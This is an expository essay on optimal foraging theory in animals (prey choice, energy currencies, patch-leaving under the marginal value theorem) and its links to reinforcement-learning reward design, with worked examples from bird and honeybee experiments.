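# Animal foraging, intrinsic motivation and the design of internal rewards for artificial agents

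## Payoff, internal reward and the parts of a foraging model

Foraging is everything an animal does to get food, including searching for it, choosing among the items it meets, and deciding when to leave a feeding place. Behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour as a product of natural selection, have modelled foraging mathematically since the 1960s. Their models predict how an animal would behave if it maximised some quantity, such as energy gained per minute, within the limits of its circumstances. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers in both fields have faced the problem that what an agent pursues can differ from what counts as its success.

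An agent's payoff is the standard that applies to it from outside, which is reproductive success for an animal and the designer's objective for an artificial agent. Its internal reward is the signal that the agent itself learns from or plans to maximise. Biologists call an animal's payoff fitness, meaning its expected contribution of offspring or genes to later generations. For a starling feeding a brood in spring, success depends on how many of its young survive to breed. The bird cannot sense that number, which takes a year or more to be settled, but it feels hunger, tastes grubs, notices its chicks begging and has some readiness to inspect unfamiliar objects.

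### Function and mechanism

The question "Why does the starling carry grubs to its nest?" has two kinds of answer. The functional answer is that starlings that did so in the past left more descendants. The mechanistic answer is that begging calls, hormones and nerve cells prompt the bird to do it. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces the division to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who separated evolutionary "why" questions from "how" questions about the way the organism works. Confusingly, Mayr called the study of mechanisms "functional biology", whereas function in the sense used here is an evolutionary matter. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded the two questions to four by adding an animal's development during its life and the history of its lineage.

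Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch to fly south on the night of 25 August. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* recounts his view that the bird migrated because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced successfully, and that there is no need to assume the warbler had fitness, or anything else, as a goal. For foraging research, it is enough that an animal does not have the goal of leaving descendants. A starling may well have the goal of catching a grub, and payoff and internal reward would still be separate.

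Tinbergen held that answers to his questions are complementary, not competing, and *Through Time and Across Traits* describes his scheme as still the standard tool in behavioural ecology. Answering one question can also help answer another. In *Foraging Theory*, Stephens (1990) illustrates this with a slide rule. Someone who mistook it for a digging tool would badly misdescribe how its parts work, because an account of mechanism already assumes some function. Stephens also considers an animal that fails to learn that a certain cue predicts food. Its nervous system may be unable to form the association, or the association may never have been worth forming. An experimenter who thinks only about mechanism will tend to miss the second possibility.

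### Decision, currency and constraint

A foraging model explains behaviour by its function. Stephens and Krebs (1986) describe its three parts in *Foraging theory*, the monograph that codified the field. The decision is what the animal controls, such as whether to attack a certain kind of prey or how long to stay at a clump of flowers. The currency is the quantity the modeller assumes the animal maximises. The constraints are the limits on the animal's choice and the facts that determine how that choice affects the currency.

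For the starling, the decision might be how many grubs to collect before flying home, and the currency might be energy delivered to the nest per minute. The constraints include the length of the flight and the difficulty of catching another grub with a full beak. The modeller uses these to calculate the load that would deliver the most energy per minute, then counts what real starlings carry. The simplest models also assume that the forager knows from the outset how rich its habitat is and recognises every kind of prey on sight. Stephens lists this assumption as a constraint too, although it seems like the absence of one, and later modellers often relax it first.

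If the birds carry smaller loads than predicted, the model may have the wrong currency, because the parent's own exhaustion matters as well as the chicks' intake. It may instead have a wrong constraint, such as an overestimate of how fast a laden starling flies. The mismatch alone does not show which is wrong, and a modeller can usually keep a favourite currency by adjusting some constraint. Modellers can guard against this by measuring the constraints separately or testing the revised model on new birds in new conditions.

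A currency is a hypothesis about what selection has favoured. Biologists can seldom measure fitness directly, and Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, note that they use proxies ranging from survival and reproduction to the energy an animal gets from foraging. The choice of currency doesn't imply anything about what the animal feels or computes. Stephens gives an example. One well-known model implies that an animal should leave a feeding place when its momentary rate of gain has dropped to the average for the whole habitat. The best departure time satisfies this mathematical condition, but the animal need not measure its rate of gain to leave at that time. It could simply leave after a fixed number of seconds, if that number happened to be right.

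The starling example therefore involves three quantities: surviving young (the payoff), energy delivered per minute (the modeller's currency), and whatever signals in the bird's brain keep it hunting or send it home (the internal reward). A good match between predicted and observed loads supports the idea that selection has favoured something like the currency, but it provides almost no evidence about what the internal reward is.

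### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has terms for that third quantity. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains the standard set-up for newcomers. Time is divided into steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its current situation, and chooses an action. The situation then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the agent receives a single number, the reward signal. A reward function determines the number for each situation. The agent's rule for choosing actions in states is its policy, and learning consists of improving the policy. The reward signal does not show which action would have been better, so the agent has to find out by trying.

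Frankenhuis and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a small bird in winter. The state is the bird's energy reserve, and the actions are its choices of where to feed each day. The richest places are also the most dangerous, because predators gather where birds do. The current reserve and the chosen place determine the probability of each possible reserve the next day. A policy specifies where to feed for each reserve level and date, and the best policy gives the bird the highest chance of surviving until spring.

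A good choice now may bring its reward much later, so the agent needs some way to add up rewards over time. The usual one is the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ the reward at the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The alternative is average reward, the total over a very long run divided by the number of steps. The two measures can lead to different choices. Suppose that every ten steps a bird is offered a choice between two units of food at the next step and three units at the fifth step, and that the following offer arrives on schedule either way. With γ = 0.9 the three units are worth 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97, so the bird should take the two. With γ = 0.95 they are worth about 2.44, so it should wait. Waiting gives the higher average reward, 0.3 units per step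 against 0.2. If the reward at each step is the net energy gained in that step, average reward equals the ecologist's long-run rate of energy intake.

A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return that will follow from each state or action. A bare hedge on the way to a rich pasture yields no food but may still have a high value, because food regularly comes after it. Values make learning from delayed rewards practical because when an action takes the agent to a state with a higher predicted return, the rise in the prediction reinforces the action before the agent gets any food.

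In the winter bird example, the "reward" is surviving the day. This suits the ecologist, who calculates the best policy by working backwards from the last day of winter, a procedure that nobody attributes to birds. It would be useless as an internal reward, because the signal would be the same every day until the bird died. "Reward" can therefore mean either the payoff or the signal an agent learns from, even within the same formalism.

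### Where an animal's rewards come from

In the usual textbook diagram, the agent sends actions to the environment and receives states and rewards in return, with the rewards coming from a "critic" located in the environment. Readers naturally take the agent to be the animal and the environment to be the woods and fields. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this picture seriously misleading for anyone interested in animals, and they divide the environment in two. In their version, the agent is only the part of the animal that does reward-based learning. The internal environment is the rest of the animal's body, including its muscles, its gut and much of its brain, and it contains the critic. The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The agent sends decisions to the body, which turns them into movements, and it receives states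 and reward signals only from the body.

Singh and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more". By this definition, a worm that a starling pulls from the turf and swallows is a reward. The reward signal is what reward neurons in the brain then produce. It depends on the bird, so a starling with a full crop gets less of a signal from the same worm than a hungry one does. Barto adds that some reward signals may need no outside object, as when a memory is pleasant to recall. For an artificial agent, the redrawn diagram means that someone has to write the critic, and nothing in the outside world determines what it should contain.

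The mathematics is the same for either way of drawing the boundary between agent and environment. Ecologists generally use "agent" to mean the whole organism and "environment" to mean its surroundings, while in reinforcement learning an animal's fat reserves are part of the environment. This difference alone can make papers that span the two fields hard to follow.

### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

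Internal reward is a standard applied inside the agent, whereas payoff is a standard applied to the agent from outside. Feeding offers clear cases in which the two differ. Singh and colleagues point out that animals will eagerly eat food that meets no evident bodily need. The taste is still an internal reward, though the payoff from that meal may be nil.

Evolution or a designer builds primary reward into an agent. Learned reward, which psychologists call secondary or conditioned reward, attaches to things that have come before primary reward in the agent's experience. For a fruit-eating bird, sweetness is rewarding from the start, and the colour of a ripe berry becomes rewarding once sweetness has followed it often enough. In a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward function corresponds to primary reward and the value function to learned reward.

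Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ in what the behaviour is for. A rat that runs down an alley to a food dish is extrinsically motivated. Under some conditions, even a hungry rat will explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake rather than for food or another external reward.

It is tempting to let this last distinction collapse into one of the others. "Intrinsic" sounds like "inside the body", but every reward signal arises inside the body, the one for food included. Nor does it help to ask where the relevant information comes from, because curiosity needs an outside object and appetite depends on an inside state. An older view, which goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, made exploration a learned reward that animals acquire because exploring has led to food. Singh and colleagues reject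 it, chiefly because exploration appears very soon after birth and keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas learned rewards fade. They class intrinsic rewards as primary. Learning can then build on them, as it does on food, so that all four combinations occur:

| What the bird responds to | Primary or learned | Extrinsic or intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness of a berry | Primary | Extrinsic |
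| Colour of a ripe berry | Learned | Extrinsic |
| Novelty of a strange thicket | Primary | Intrinsic |
| A path that has often led to strange thickets | Learned | Intrinsic |

The table omits surviving young because they are the payoff. Singh and colleagues doubt that the right-hand column marks a sharp division. They argue that sweetness and novelty both became rewarding because they helped animals reproduce. Sweetness did so more directly and reliably than novelty, and other rewards can fall anywhere between the two.

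### How the two fields came to share a question

Hayden and Walton (2014), in *Neuroscience of foraging*, date foraging theory to the 1960s, when behavioural ecologists borrowed from the microeconomics of the 1940s and 1950s and began to treat fitness as a good that a decision-maker could maximise. The ecologist Eric Charnov then gave the subject an explicit mathematical theory and the phrase "optimal foraging". According to *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, most later experiments drew on a review he wrote with Graham Pyke and Ronald Pulliam. Stephens regrets the phrase "optimal foraging" because it sounds like a claim about the single best way to forage, which the theory does not make.

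The early models treated each choice as independent, but what a bird eats today alters what it should risk tomorrow. So ecologists turned to the mathematics of optimal control that Richard Bellman had published in 1957. Reinforcement learning drew on the same mathematics. As Frankenhuis and colleagues explain, its most widely used algorithms approximate Bellman's method when the problem is too large to solve exactly or the probabilities are unknown. Reinforcement learning also draws on animal psychology, through Edward Thorndike's principle that an action followed by a satisfying result becomes more likely.

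Foraging ecology and reinforcement-learning theory both left the internal reward signal unexplained. An ecologist could propose a currency without specifying any signal in the animal's head. Barto observes that reinforcement-learning theory takes the reward signal as given, regardless of what generates it. He counts this as a strength because it let the theory develop without assumptions about particular animals or machines, but it left open what the signal ought to be. Singh and colleagues studied that question by scoring simulated agents on a separate measure of fitness and searching for the reward function under which the agents scored best.

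## Choosing food: the prey model and the choice of currency

Foraging theory began with the question of which foods an animal should eat. Green, a mathematician, dates its start to late 1966, when *The American Naturalist* published two papers on the question back to back. MacArthur and Pianka considered how the best choice of prey and feeding place would affect the breadth of a species' niche, and Emlen developed a mathematical model of diet. Ecologists now call the standard version the prey model. In it, an animal decides whether to attack each kind of item when it meets one. The model's currency, the quantity the animal is assumed to maximize, is the long-run average rate of net energy gain.

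### Why some food is not worth eating

In the prey model, a bird meets food items one at a time and at random. Each kind of item has an energy yield e, in joules; a handling time h, the number of seconds the bird needs to catch, open and swallow it; and an encounter rate λ, the number of such items the bird meets per second of searching. The bird cannot search while it handles food. It recognises each item instantly, knows all three values for every kind, and loses no time by skipping an item.

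In T seconds of searching, the bird meets λT items of a given kind. If it eats them all, they yield λTe joules and take λTh seconds to handle. Summed over all the kinds it accepts, the energy is TΣλe and the total time, searching included, is T + TΣλh. Dividing energy by time removes T and leaves the long-run rate:

R = Σλe / (1 + Σλh)

Kinds that the bird refuses appear in neither sum, so its problem is to decide which ones to let in. Take one kind and let p be the probability that the bird attacks it. Write A for Σλe over the rest of the diet, and B for 1 + Σλh over the rest of the diet. Then

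R = (A + pλe) / (B + pλh)

The ratio A/B is the rate at which the bird would gain energy without this food. The ratio e/h, which ecologists call profitability, is the rate at which it gains energy while handling the food. Adding the food moves the overall rate towards e/h, so increasing p always raises R if e/h is higher than A/B and always lowers R if e/h is lower. The bird should therefore take the food either always or never. The best diet comes from ranking the foods by e/h and adding them from the top until the next one's e/h is lower than the rate already achieved.

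Suppose the bird eats grubs and beetles. A grub yields 10 J and takes 5 s to handle, and the bird meets one for every 10 s of searching (λ = 0.1). If it eats only grubs, it gains 1/1.5, or about 0.67 J/s. A beetle yields 3 J in 6 s, or 0.5 J/s. The bird should refuse it, because in those 6 s it could gain about 4 J at the background rate, the average for the habitat. If grubs become scarcer and the bird meets one only every 25 s of searching (λ = 0.04), eating only grubs yields 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33 J/s. The beetle is then worth eating, because the bird would otherwise gain only about 2 J in 6 s. The bird should start eating beetles once it takes more than 15 s of searching, on average, to meet a grub.

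The abundance of beetles does not affect whether the bird should eat them. Their encounter rate cancels out of the comparison between e/h and A/B, because each beetle yields 3 J for 6 s of handling however many there are. In the rich habitat, eating beetles would lower the bird's rate from 0.67 to 0.62 J/s if they were as common as grubs, and to 0.53 J/s if they were ten times as common. That abundance makes no difference to the choice is the model's least intuitive prediction, and it depends on the assumption that ignoring an item takes no time. A bird that had to stop and inspect each beetle before rejecting it would lose more time as beetles became more common.

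### Great tits at a moving belt

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested the model with five captive birds. Two kinds of mealworm pieces, one more profitable than the other, travelled past each bird on a moving belt, so the experimenters could set how often the bird encountered each kind. When both kinds were rare, the birds took them indiscriminately. When the more profitable kind came more often, the birds ignored much of the less profitable kind, whether it was rare or common. This result supports the prediction that the abundance of a less profitable food should not affect whether an animal eats it.

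However, the birds did not switch in a single step. Over a range of conditions, they took some of the poor prey and left the rest, a pattern ecologists call partial preference. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling to keep track of how common and profitable each kind was. The basic model does not include sampling because its forager already knows both.

Sampling is only one possible explanation for partial preferences. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, treated camouflaged prey as a signal-detection problem, in which the bird must decide on uncertain evidence whether it is looking at food. The best probability of attack then lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the relative frequency of the prey. Great tits adjusted their attacks in the predicted direction, but late. Their behaviour suited average conditions over several hours, reaching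 back into the previous day, better than it suited current conditions. Stephens showed that any random variation in the animal's choices removes the sharp step. Krivan (2010) derived partial preferences from the effect of consumers' choices on the prey population, and so on the consumers' own fitness.

The example gives another reason to expect a blurred switch. In the rich habitat, a bird that wrongly eats every beetle loses about 7% of its intake when beetles are as common as grubs, and almost nothing near the switching point. Selection against such small errors is weak, so the all-or-nothing rule is a poor test of how well the theory describes birds.

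The wider record is similarly uneven. Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies of the prey model and the related patch model, which predicts when an animal should leave a feeding place. Stephens reports that they found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies had not set out to test quantitative predictions. Experiments have consistently contradicted the prediction of absolute preferences, and results on the effect of a food's own abundance are mixed. The prediction that animals tend to prefer more profitable prey has much stronger support. Even Gray, a severe critic of the theory, found support for it in over 75% of the relevant studies, though he dismissed the finding as obvious. Schoener replied that before foraging theory, ecologists had mainly argued over whether animals were selective at all.

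Some tests could not have settled whether the prey model is correct. As Stephens points out, an animal's diet depends both on where and how it looks for food and on what it attacks once it finds something. Stomach contents reflect both, but the prey model covers only the choice of what to attack. Prey "types" are also defined by what the forager can tell apart, so large and small caterpillars of a single species may count as different types.

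### Gross rate, net rate and efficiency

So far the currency has been energy per unit of time. Two ways of getting food can differ in what they cost as well as in what they yield, and the choice of currency then matters a great deal. Take a bird that can forage on foot or on the wing, in trips of 10 s each:

| | Walking | Flying |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained per trip | 10 J | 40 J |
| Energy spent per trip | 2 J | 20 J |
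| Gross rate (gain per second) | 1 J/s | 4 J/s |
| Net rate (gain minus spending, per second) | 0.8 J/s | 2 J/s |
| Efficiency (gain per joule spent) | 5 | 2 |

Some researchers define efficiency as net gain per joule spent. This definition lowers each figure in the last row by 1, so it never changes the ranking.

Early foraging theorists considered efficiency, the energy gained per unit of energy spent, but rejected it. Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994) reconstruct the argument in *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory*. Suppose an animal could gain 2 J by spending 1 J, or 5 J by spending 3 J. The first option is more efficient, but the second leaves the animal with an extra joule, because the food more than replaces the additional energy spent.

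The flaw is in that last condition. If the bird in the table has 100 s and no limit on the energy it can spend, it can make ten trips, which net 200 J by flying or 80 J by walking. If it has unlimited time but only 20 J to spend, and can't draw on the food it collects, it can make one flight for a net 20 J or ten walks for a net 80 J. The better option therefore depends on whether time or energy runs out first.

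### Honeybees that fly home half full

A honeybee weighs about 70 mg and carries nectar to the hive in its crop, an expandable pouch that holds about 36 mg of sugar when full. Bees often go home with the crop only partly filled, even when the source shows no sign of running dry. A forager that maximised its rate of collecting would stay until its crop was full.

Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, proposed that the weight of the load explains this. A loaded bee burns more energy in flight, by roughly 1% per extra milligram on their estimate. Each drop it collects therefore increases the energy it uses on all later flights between flowers, so its returns diminish even when the flowers are equally rewarding. Both net rate and efficiency can then favour leaving early, but by very different amounts. With 20 s of flying between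 flowers, a bee that maximised its net rate of delivery to the hive would visit 55 flowers, about a full crop, while one that maximised efficiency would leave after 19.

The experimenters trained twelve marked worker bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 m from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution, and the experimenters refilled it after every visit. They used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly before it could land again, from about 4 s for one bee to about 50 s for another. They compared each bee's number of flower visits with predictions calculated from that bee's own travel, handling and hive times. The observed numbers differed sharply from the rate model's predictions but did not differ significantly from the efficiency model's. Doubling or halving the assumed metabolic energy use did not reverse the result, though the efficiency model fitted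 less well when flights between flowers were long.

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues argued that a worker bee can spend only a limited amount of energy on flight in her lifetime. As she uses it up, her flight metabolism deteriorates until she can no longer forage, and eating does not restore it. If the colony can raise only a limited number of workers in a season, it collects the most nectar when each worker forages efficiently, gathering as much as possible for the energy she spends on flight.

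Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) acknowledged in *Central-place foraging in honey bees* that they had arrived at that explanation after seeing the result. They therefore tested the model on data that Núñez had collected with flights of 100 to 2,000 m. Núñez's bees filled their crops more fully when nectar flowed faster and when the hive was further away, as both currencies predict. To match the actual loads, however, the rate model had to assume that carrying nectar used more energy than physiological measurements allowed, whereas the efficiency model fitted with a value inside the permitted range. At high flows, though, the efficiency model predicted full crops at every distance, and bees flying 600 m or less did not fill theirs completely.

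Other researchers have since questioned the premise about weight. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees at a food source with the same crop load had higher metabolic rates when the reward came faster, which suggests some motivational drive, and concludes that the efficiency hypothesis "loses support". Higginson and Gilbert (2004), however, cite later measurements in which crop load did affect energy use. They also note that bee researchers have usually assumed that bees maximise efficiency, while regarding rate of gain as important too. Núñez had a different explanation, that a bee which stays away too long misses information from her hive-mates about other food sources. The crop-load data are strong evidence against simple rate maximising, but weaker evidence that efficiency should replace it.

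### Starlings at the point of indifference

Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, compared the same currencies more directly. Their starlings could get food by walking, which used little energy but yielded food slowly, or by flying, which used much more energy but yielded food quickly. The experimenters fixed the amount of flying required for one reward, then adjusted the amount of walking until a bird chose each option equally often. They repeated this procedure, called a titration, for 11 different amounts of flying.

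The walking and flying bird in the table shows why the method separates the currencies so well. Suppose that a bird must fly for 10 s, using 2 J/s, to get a 40 J reward, and that walking uses 0.2 J/s. If it maximises gross rate, it should be willing to walk for up to 10 s to get the same reward. If it maximises net rate, the limit rises to about 18 s, because walking saves energy. If it maximises efficiency, the limit is 100 s. These predictions are easy to tell apart, and an experimenter can test them at each of the eleven flight costs.

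Net rate best predicted both the direction and the size of the birds' preferences. But Bautista and colleagues also found that the starlings foraged for only a fraction of the time available, and none of the three currencies could explain why they rested for the remainder. The researchers suggest two possible explanations. Danger from predators may differ between foraging and resting but differ little between walking and flying, so it would affect how long a bird forages but not whether it walks or flies. Alternatively, the birds may have rested because the experiment required a fixed amount of work per reward. In nature, the effort needed to get the next item varies unpredictably, and the starlings' motivational mechanisms may respond differently to a fixed schedule.

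An animal that changes its foraging method in the field has not necessarily changed its currency. The field study *Test of theory of foraging mode* found that goldcrests, tiny birds of spruce forest, hover for prey when food is abundant and use methods that take less energy but yield less food when it is scarce. They foraged without a break through the winter day and into dusk, which suggests that time was their limit. A time-limited bird can still have reason to save energy. If food becomes half as plentiful for the bird in the table, a walk gains 5 J and uses 2 J, while a flight gains 20 J and uses 20 J. Walking then has both the higher net rate and the higher efficiency.

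### When time runs out and when energy does

Ydenberg and colleagues tried to explain why some animals forage as if maximizing efficiency and others as if maximizing rate. They proposed that both can be ways of maximizing a single currency, the total net energy gained in a day. Suppose an animal can forage in several ways, each with a rate of energy gain b and a rate of energy use c. It has T seconds a day to forage, and its gut can absorb at most K joules in that day.

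An animal feeding itself stops when it runs out of time or its gut is full. Suppose it takes in energy at rate b and spends it at rate c. If the available time T runs out first, its net gain is (b − c)T, so the best method is the one with the highest net rate. If its gut fills first, it has taken in K joules over K/b seconds and spent cK/b joules. Its net gain is then K(1 − c/b), which is greatest when the efficiency, b/c, is greatest. A faster but less efficient method would fill the gut sooner but leave a smaller net gain.

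Ydenberg and colleagues call it provisioning when an animal gathers food for its young, its colony or a store. Delivery has no such ceiling, since a parent can carry home far more than it could digest. Its own spending does have one, because over any long period it cannot burn more than it absorbs. Male kestrels feeding a brood routinely reach that limit. A provisioner whose energy runs out first delivers most by being efficient. If time is the limit, it must leave part of the day for feeding itself, and its total delivery is

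bTs / (s + c)

where s is the net rate at which it can feed itself. When s is small compared with c, this is close to (b/c)sT, and the efficient method wins. When s is large, it approaches bT, and the fast method wins. If the bird in the table has 100 s and feeds itself at 0.2 J/s, it can deliver 50 J by walking or 36 J by flying. If it feeds itself at 2 J/s, it can deliver 91 J by walking or 200 J by flying. A parent short of time may therefore look like an efficiency maximiser merely because its own meals are slow to find.

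The account fits the honeybees, which provision a hive, and the flight speeds of black terns and Lapland longspurs carrying food to their young. It is harder to apply to those of Bautista's starlings that had time to spare. Ydenberg and colleagues say that when an animal can comfortably meet its needs, other drawbacks of foraging may determine which method is best. To net 80 J, the bird in the table needs 100 s walking but only 40 s flying. If danger comes mainly from being out foraging, the method with the highest net rate is best because it gets the bird back under cover soonest. That would agree with the suggestion about predators, though nobody measured the danger in the starling experiment.

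Ydenberg and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the foragers in earlier studies had run short of time, energy or neither. To find out, they proposed an experiment that would make it easier or harder for a parent to feed itself while leaving the food for its young unchanged. The parent should shift from efficient methods towards fast ones as feeding itself becomes easier.

### The charge that currencies are picked after the fact

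If a model that assumes animals maximize their rate of energy gain fails, an ecologist can try one based on efficiency, and if that fails, add the risk of predation. Critics thought this made the approach unfalsifiable. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused evolutionary biologists of dividing animals into separate traits, inventing an adaptive story for each, and replacing any story that failed with another of the same kind. They wanted biologists to take seriously the possibility that a trait is a by-product, like the tapering spaces left when builders set a dome on arches.

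Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, extended the attack to foraging theory. One of their deeper objections is that an animal's life does not divide into independent activities. If a bird feeds below its maximum rate because it has to watch for hawks, there is no reason to expect selection to maximise its feeding rate alone. Another is that a biologist can always find, after the fact, some function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. Since no one can know the right function beforehand, a model that fits the behaviour well may still assume the wrong one.

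In Pierce and Ollason's most concrete example, great tits stayed in each patch of food longer than the theory predicted. The experimenter, Cowie, then allowed for a difference between the energy used in searching and in travelling, and the predictions matched the birds' behaviour. Pierce and Ollason say that he should then have measured the energy used in each. They compare such repairs to the epicycles that astronomers added to planetary orbits, which made the predictions very accurate although the underlying model was still wrong.

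Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel, a co-author of the honeybee study, replied in the same journal issue. They argued that anyone who took the critique seriously would have to reject scientific theory in general, and that "fitness" has a definite technical meaning within any given model. They agreed with some of the later items on the list, which concern how ecologists had tested foraging models. The evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith offered another defence, that ecologists assume optimality and test particular hypotheses about what a behaviour is for. Pierce and Ollason answered that in that case no result can be evidence that animals forage optimally.

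The critics are right about that, but it matters little as long as nobody claims otherwise. It matters more that experiments can reject a particular currency, and they have. Net rate failed with the bees, and efficiency failed with the starlings when experimenters compared the currencies side by side while varying the effort needed to get food. The bee work also did some of what the critics demanded by applying a currency to data from a different setting and checking whether it required impossible physiology. Kacelnik and colleagues note that rejecting one model is clear progress, but failing to reject another does not prove it right.

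The critics are still right to demand independent measurement, as the dispute over how much energy a loaded bee uses shows. The efficiency model's fit depends on an estimate of the energy used to carry a load, which its proponents took from other studies. Ydenberg's proposed experiment would be more persuasive than another good fit, because it would test an advance prediction of how behaviour should change when the experimenter alters the limit.

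### Pricing the limiting resource

A designer can use an ecologist's currency as an agent's internal reward. The designer of a sample-gathering robot may know the goal exactly, which is to gather as much useful material as possible by the end of the mission, and still choose a poor reward by misjudging which resource will run out. A robot with the bird's figures for walking and flying will learn to fly if it is trained to maximise net gain per second. If it is then sent out with 20 J of battery energy and no charger, it will net a quarter of what a walking robot would.

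The designer can deal with this by penalising use of the scarce resource. Let the reward for each trip be the energy gained minus k times the energy spent. With k = 1 the reward is ordinary net gain, and flying scores 20 against 8 for walking. The two methods score equally when 10 − 2k = 40 − 20k, which gives k of about 1.67. If k is any higher, the robot walks. The correct k depends on the robot's circumstances, so the designer has to measure the battery, the charging time and the length of the mission. The designer cannot infer k by watching a robot that already performs well, because a wide range of values produces the same behaviour.

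Sometimes time and energy both limit foraging. With 100 s and 100 J to spend, ten walks net 80 J and five flights net 100 J, but four flights and six walks net 128 J. A robot that always takes the higher-scoring trip will not find this mixture at any fixed weight on energy spent other than 1.67. At 1.67 the two trips score the same, so the robot might choose any mixture. It needs a reward or a policy that takes account of how much time and energy remain.

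## Leaving a patch: the marginal value theorem in animals and trained agents

The prey model deals with food that an animal meets one item at a time, but much food comes in clumps, which ecologists call patches. The longer a bird feeds in one patch, such as a bush or tussock, the less it finds per minute. It has to decide when to give up what remains and spend time travelling to a fresh patch. In 1976 Charnov published the standard answer, the marginal value theorem. An animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there has fallen to the background rate.

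### Deriving the rule

Let g(t) be the food a bird has collected after t minutes in a patch, and let τ be the number of minutes it takes to reach the next one. If all patches are alike, the bird repeats the same cycle of travelling and feeding, and its long-run rate of gain is

R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

Another moment in the patch adds food at the rate g′(t), the slope of the gain curve. While the slope is steeper than R, staying raises the average. Once the slope is shallower, staying lowers it. So R is highest at the stay for which

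g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The left-hand side is the current rate of gain and the right-hand side is the background rate.

In a patch of ten items, a bird might find g(t) = 10t/(t + 4) of them in t minutes, which means five in the first four minutes and the rest more and more slowly. It should leave when the slope of this curve, 40/(t + 4)², equals its average gain per minute including travel, g(t)/(t + τ), where τ is the travel time. This gives t² = 4τ. If travel takes 9 minutes, the bird should stay for 6 and collect 6 items, an average of 0.4 per minute. If travel takes 25 minutes, it should stay for 10 and collect about 7 items, an average of about 0.20 per minute.

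Charnov's version allows for several kinds of patch and for the energy spent on searching and travelling. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) restates his derivation, in which the animal leaves each kind of patch when its rate of gain there falls to the same value. Suppose the bird with 9 minutes of travel finds a rare patch with only a quarter of the usual food, so that g(t) = 2.5t/(t + 4). Its rate of gain there falls to 0.4 items per minute after one minute, so it should leave then.

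A poor habitat has a different effect from a single poor patch. If every patch held a quarter of the usual food, the background rate would fall to 0.1, but the best stay would still be 6 minutes. Reducing food everywhere by the same factor doesn't change the best stay, because the returns from staying and from leaving fall equally. Longer journeys reduce only the return from leaving, which is why experimenters usually vary travel time.

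Leaving late reduces a forager's intake rate less than leaving early by the same amount. With 9 minutes of travel, a bird that stays for 3 minutes gets 0.357 items per minute, 11% less than if it stayed for 6. It would have to stay for 12 minutes to do as badly. A forager that cannot time its departures exactly should therefore aim to leave a little late. If half its stays are 3 minutes shorter than intended and half are 3 minutes longer, it gets 0.374 items per minute by aiming for 6 minutes and 0.379 by aiming for 7.

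### Charging for time

The theorem can also be written as a charge on time. Suppose the bird pays R items for every minute, whether it is feeding or travelling. A cycle is then worth

g(t) − R × (t + τ)

With 9 minutes of travel and a charge of 0.4 items per minute, a stay of 6 minutes breaks even, since the bird collects 6 items and is charged 6 for the 15 minutes. A stay of 3 minutes loses about 0.5 items, and one of 12 minutes loses 0.9. If the charge were lower, some stays would collect more than they were charged, so the bird could gather food at a higher rate than the charge assumed. The background rate is the one charge at which the best stay breaks even. In the prey model, the same charge determines whether a beetle is worth the seconds it takes to eat.

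Average-reward reinforcement learning works this way. The agent keeps an estimate of its average reward per step, subtracts it from each reward, and values an action by the sum of the differences that follow. It does not need to know the average beforehand. A bird that wrongly guessed 0.2 items per minute would stay for about 10 minutes and find that it had gained 0.375 items per minute over the cycle. If it used that rate as its new estimate, it would stay for 6.3 minutes next time and gain 0.3997 items per minute.

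Real learners presumably adjust more gradually. In *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning*, Harhen and Bornstein fitted one such model to people's choices. The forager divides each reward by the time it took and moves its estimate of the average reward rate part of the way towards the result, and further after a longer action. It needs only this running average and a prediction of the next gain. In *Revisiting foraging approaches in neuroscience*, Hall-McMaster and Luyckx (2019) cite an experiment by Constantino and Daw in which a rule based on the theorem predicted people's individual choices better than temporal-difference learning, which learns values for staying and leaving from errors in its own predictions.

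### Great tits, dung flies and the habit of staying too long

Richard Cowie's 1977 experiment on great tits is the classic quantitative test of the marginal value theorem. He let hungry birds forage in two settings that differed only in the travel between patches. The birds stayed longer in each patch when travel was longer, as the theorem predicts, but the lengths of their stays matched its predictions only after he made the energy correction that Pierce and Ollason criticised.

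The correction at least works in the right direction. When travel uses more energy than searching, the net background rate falls, so the animal should stay longer. If each minute of travel used the energy of 0.1 items more than a minute of searching, the bird in the example should stay 6.8 minutes instead of 6.

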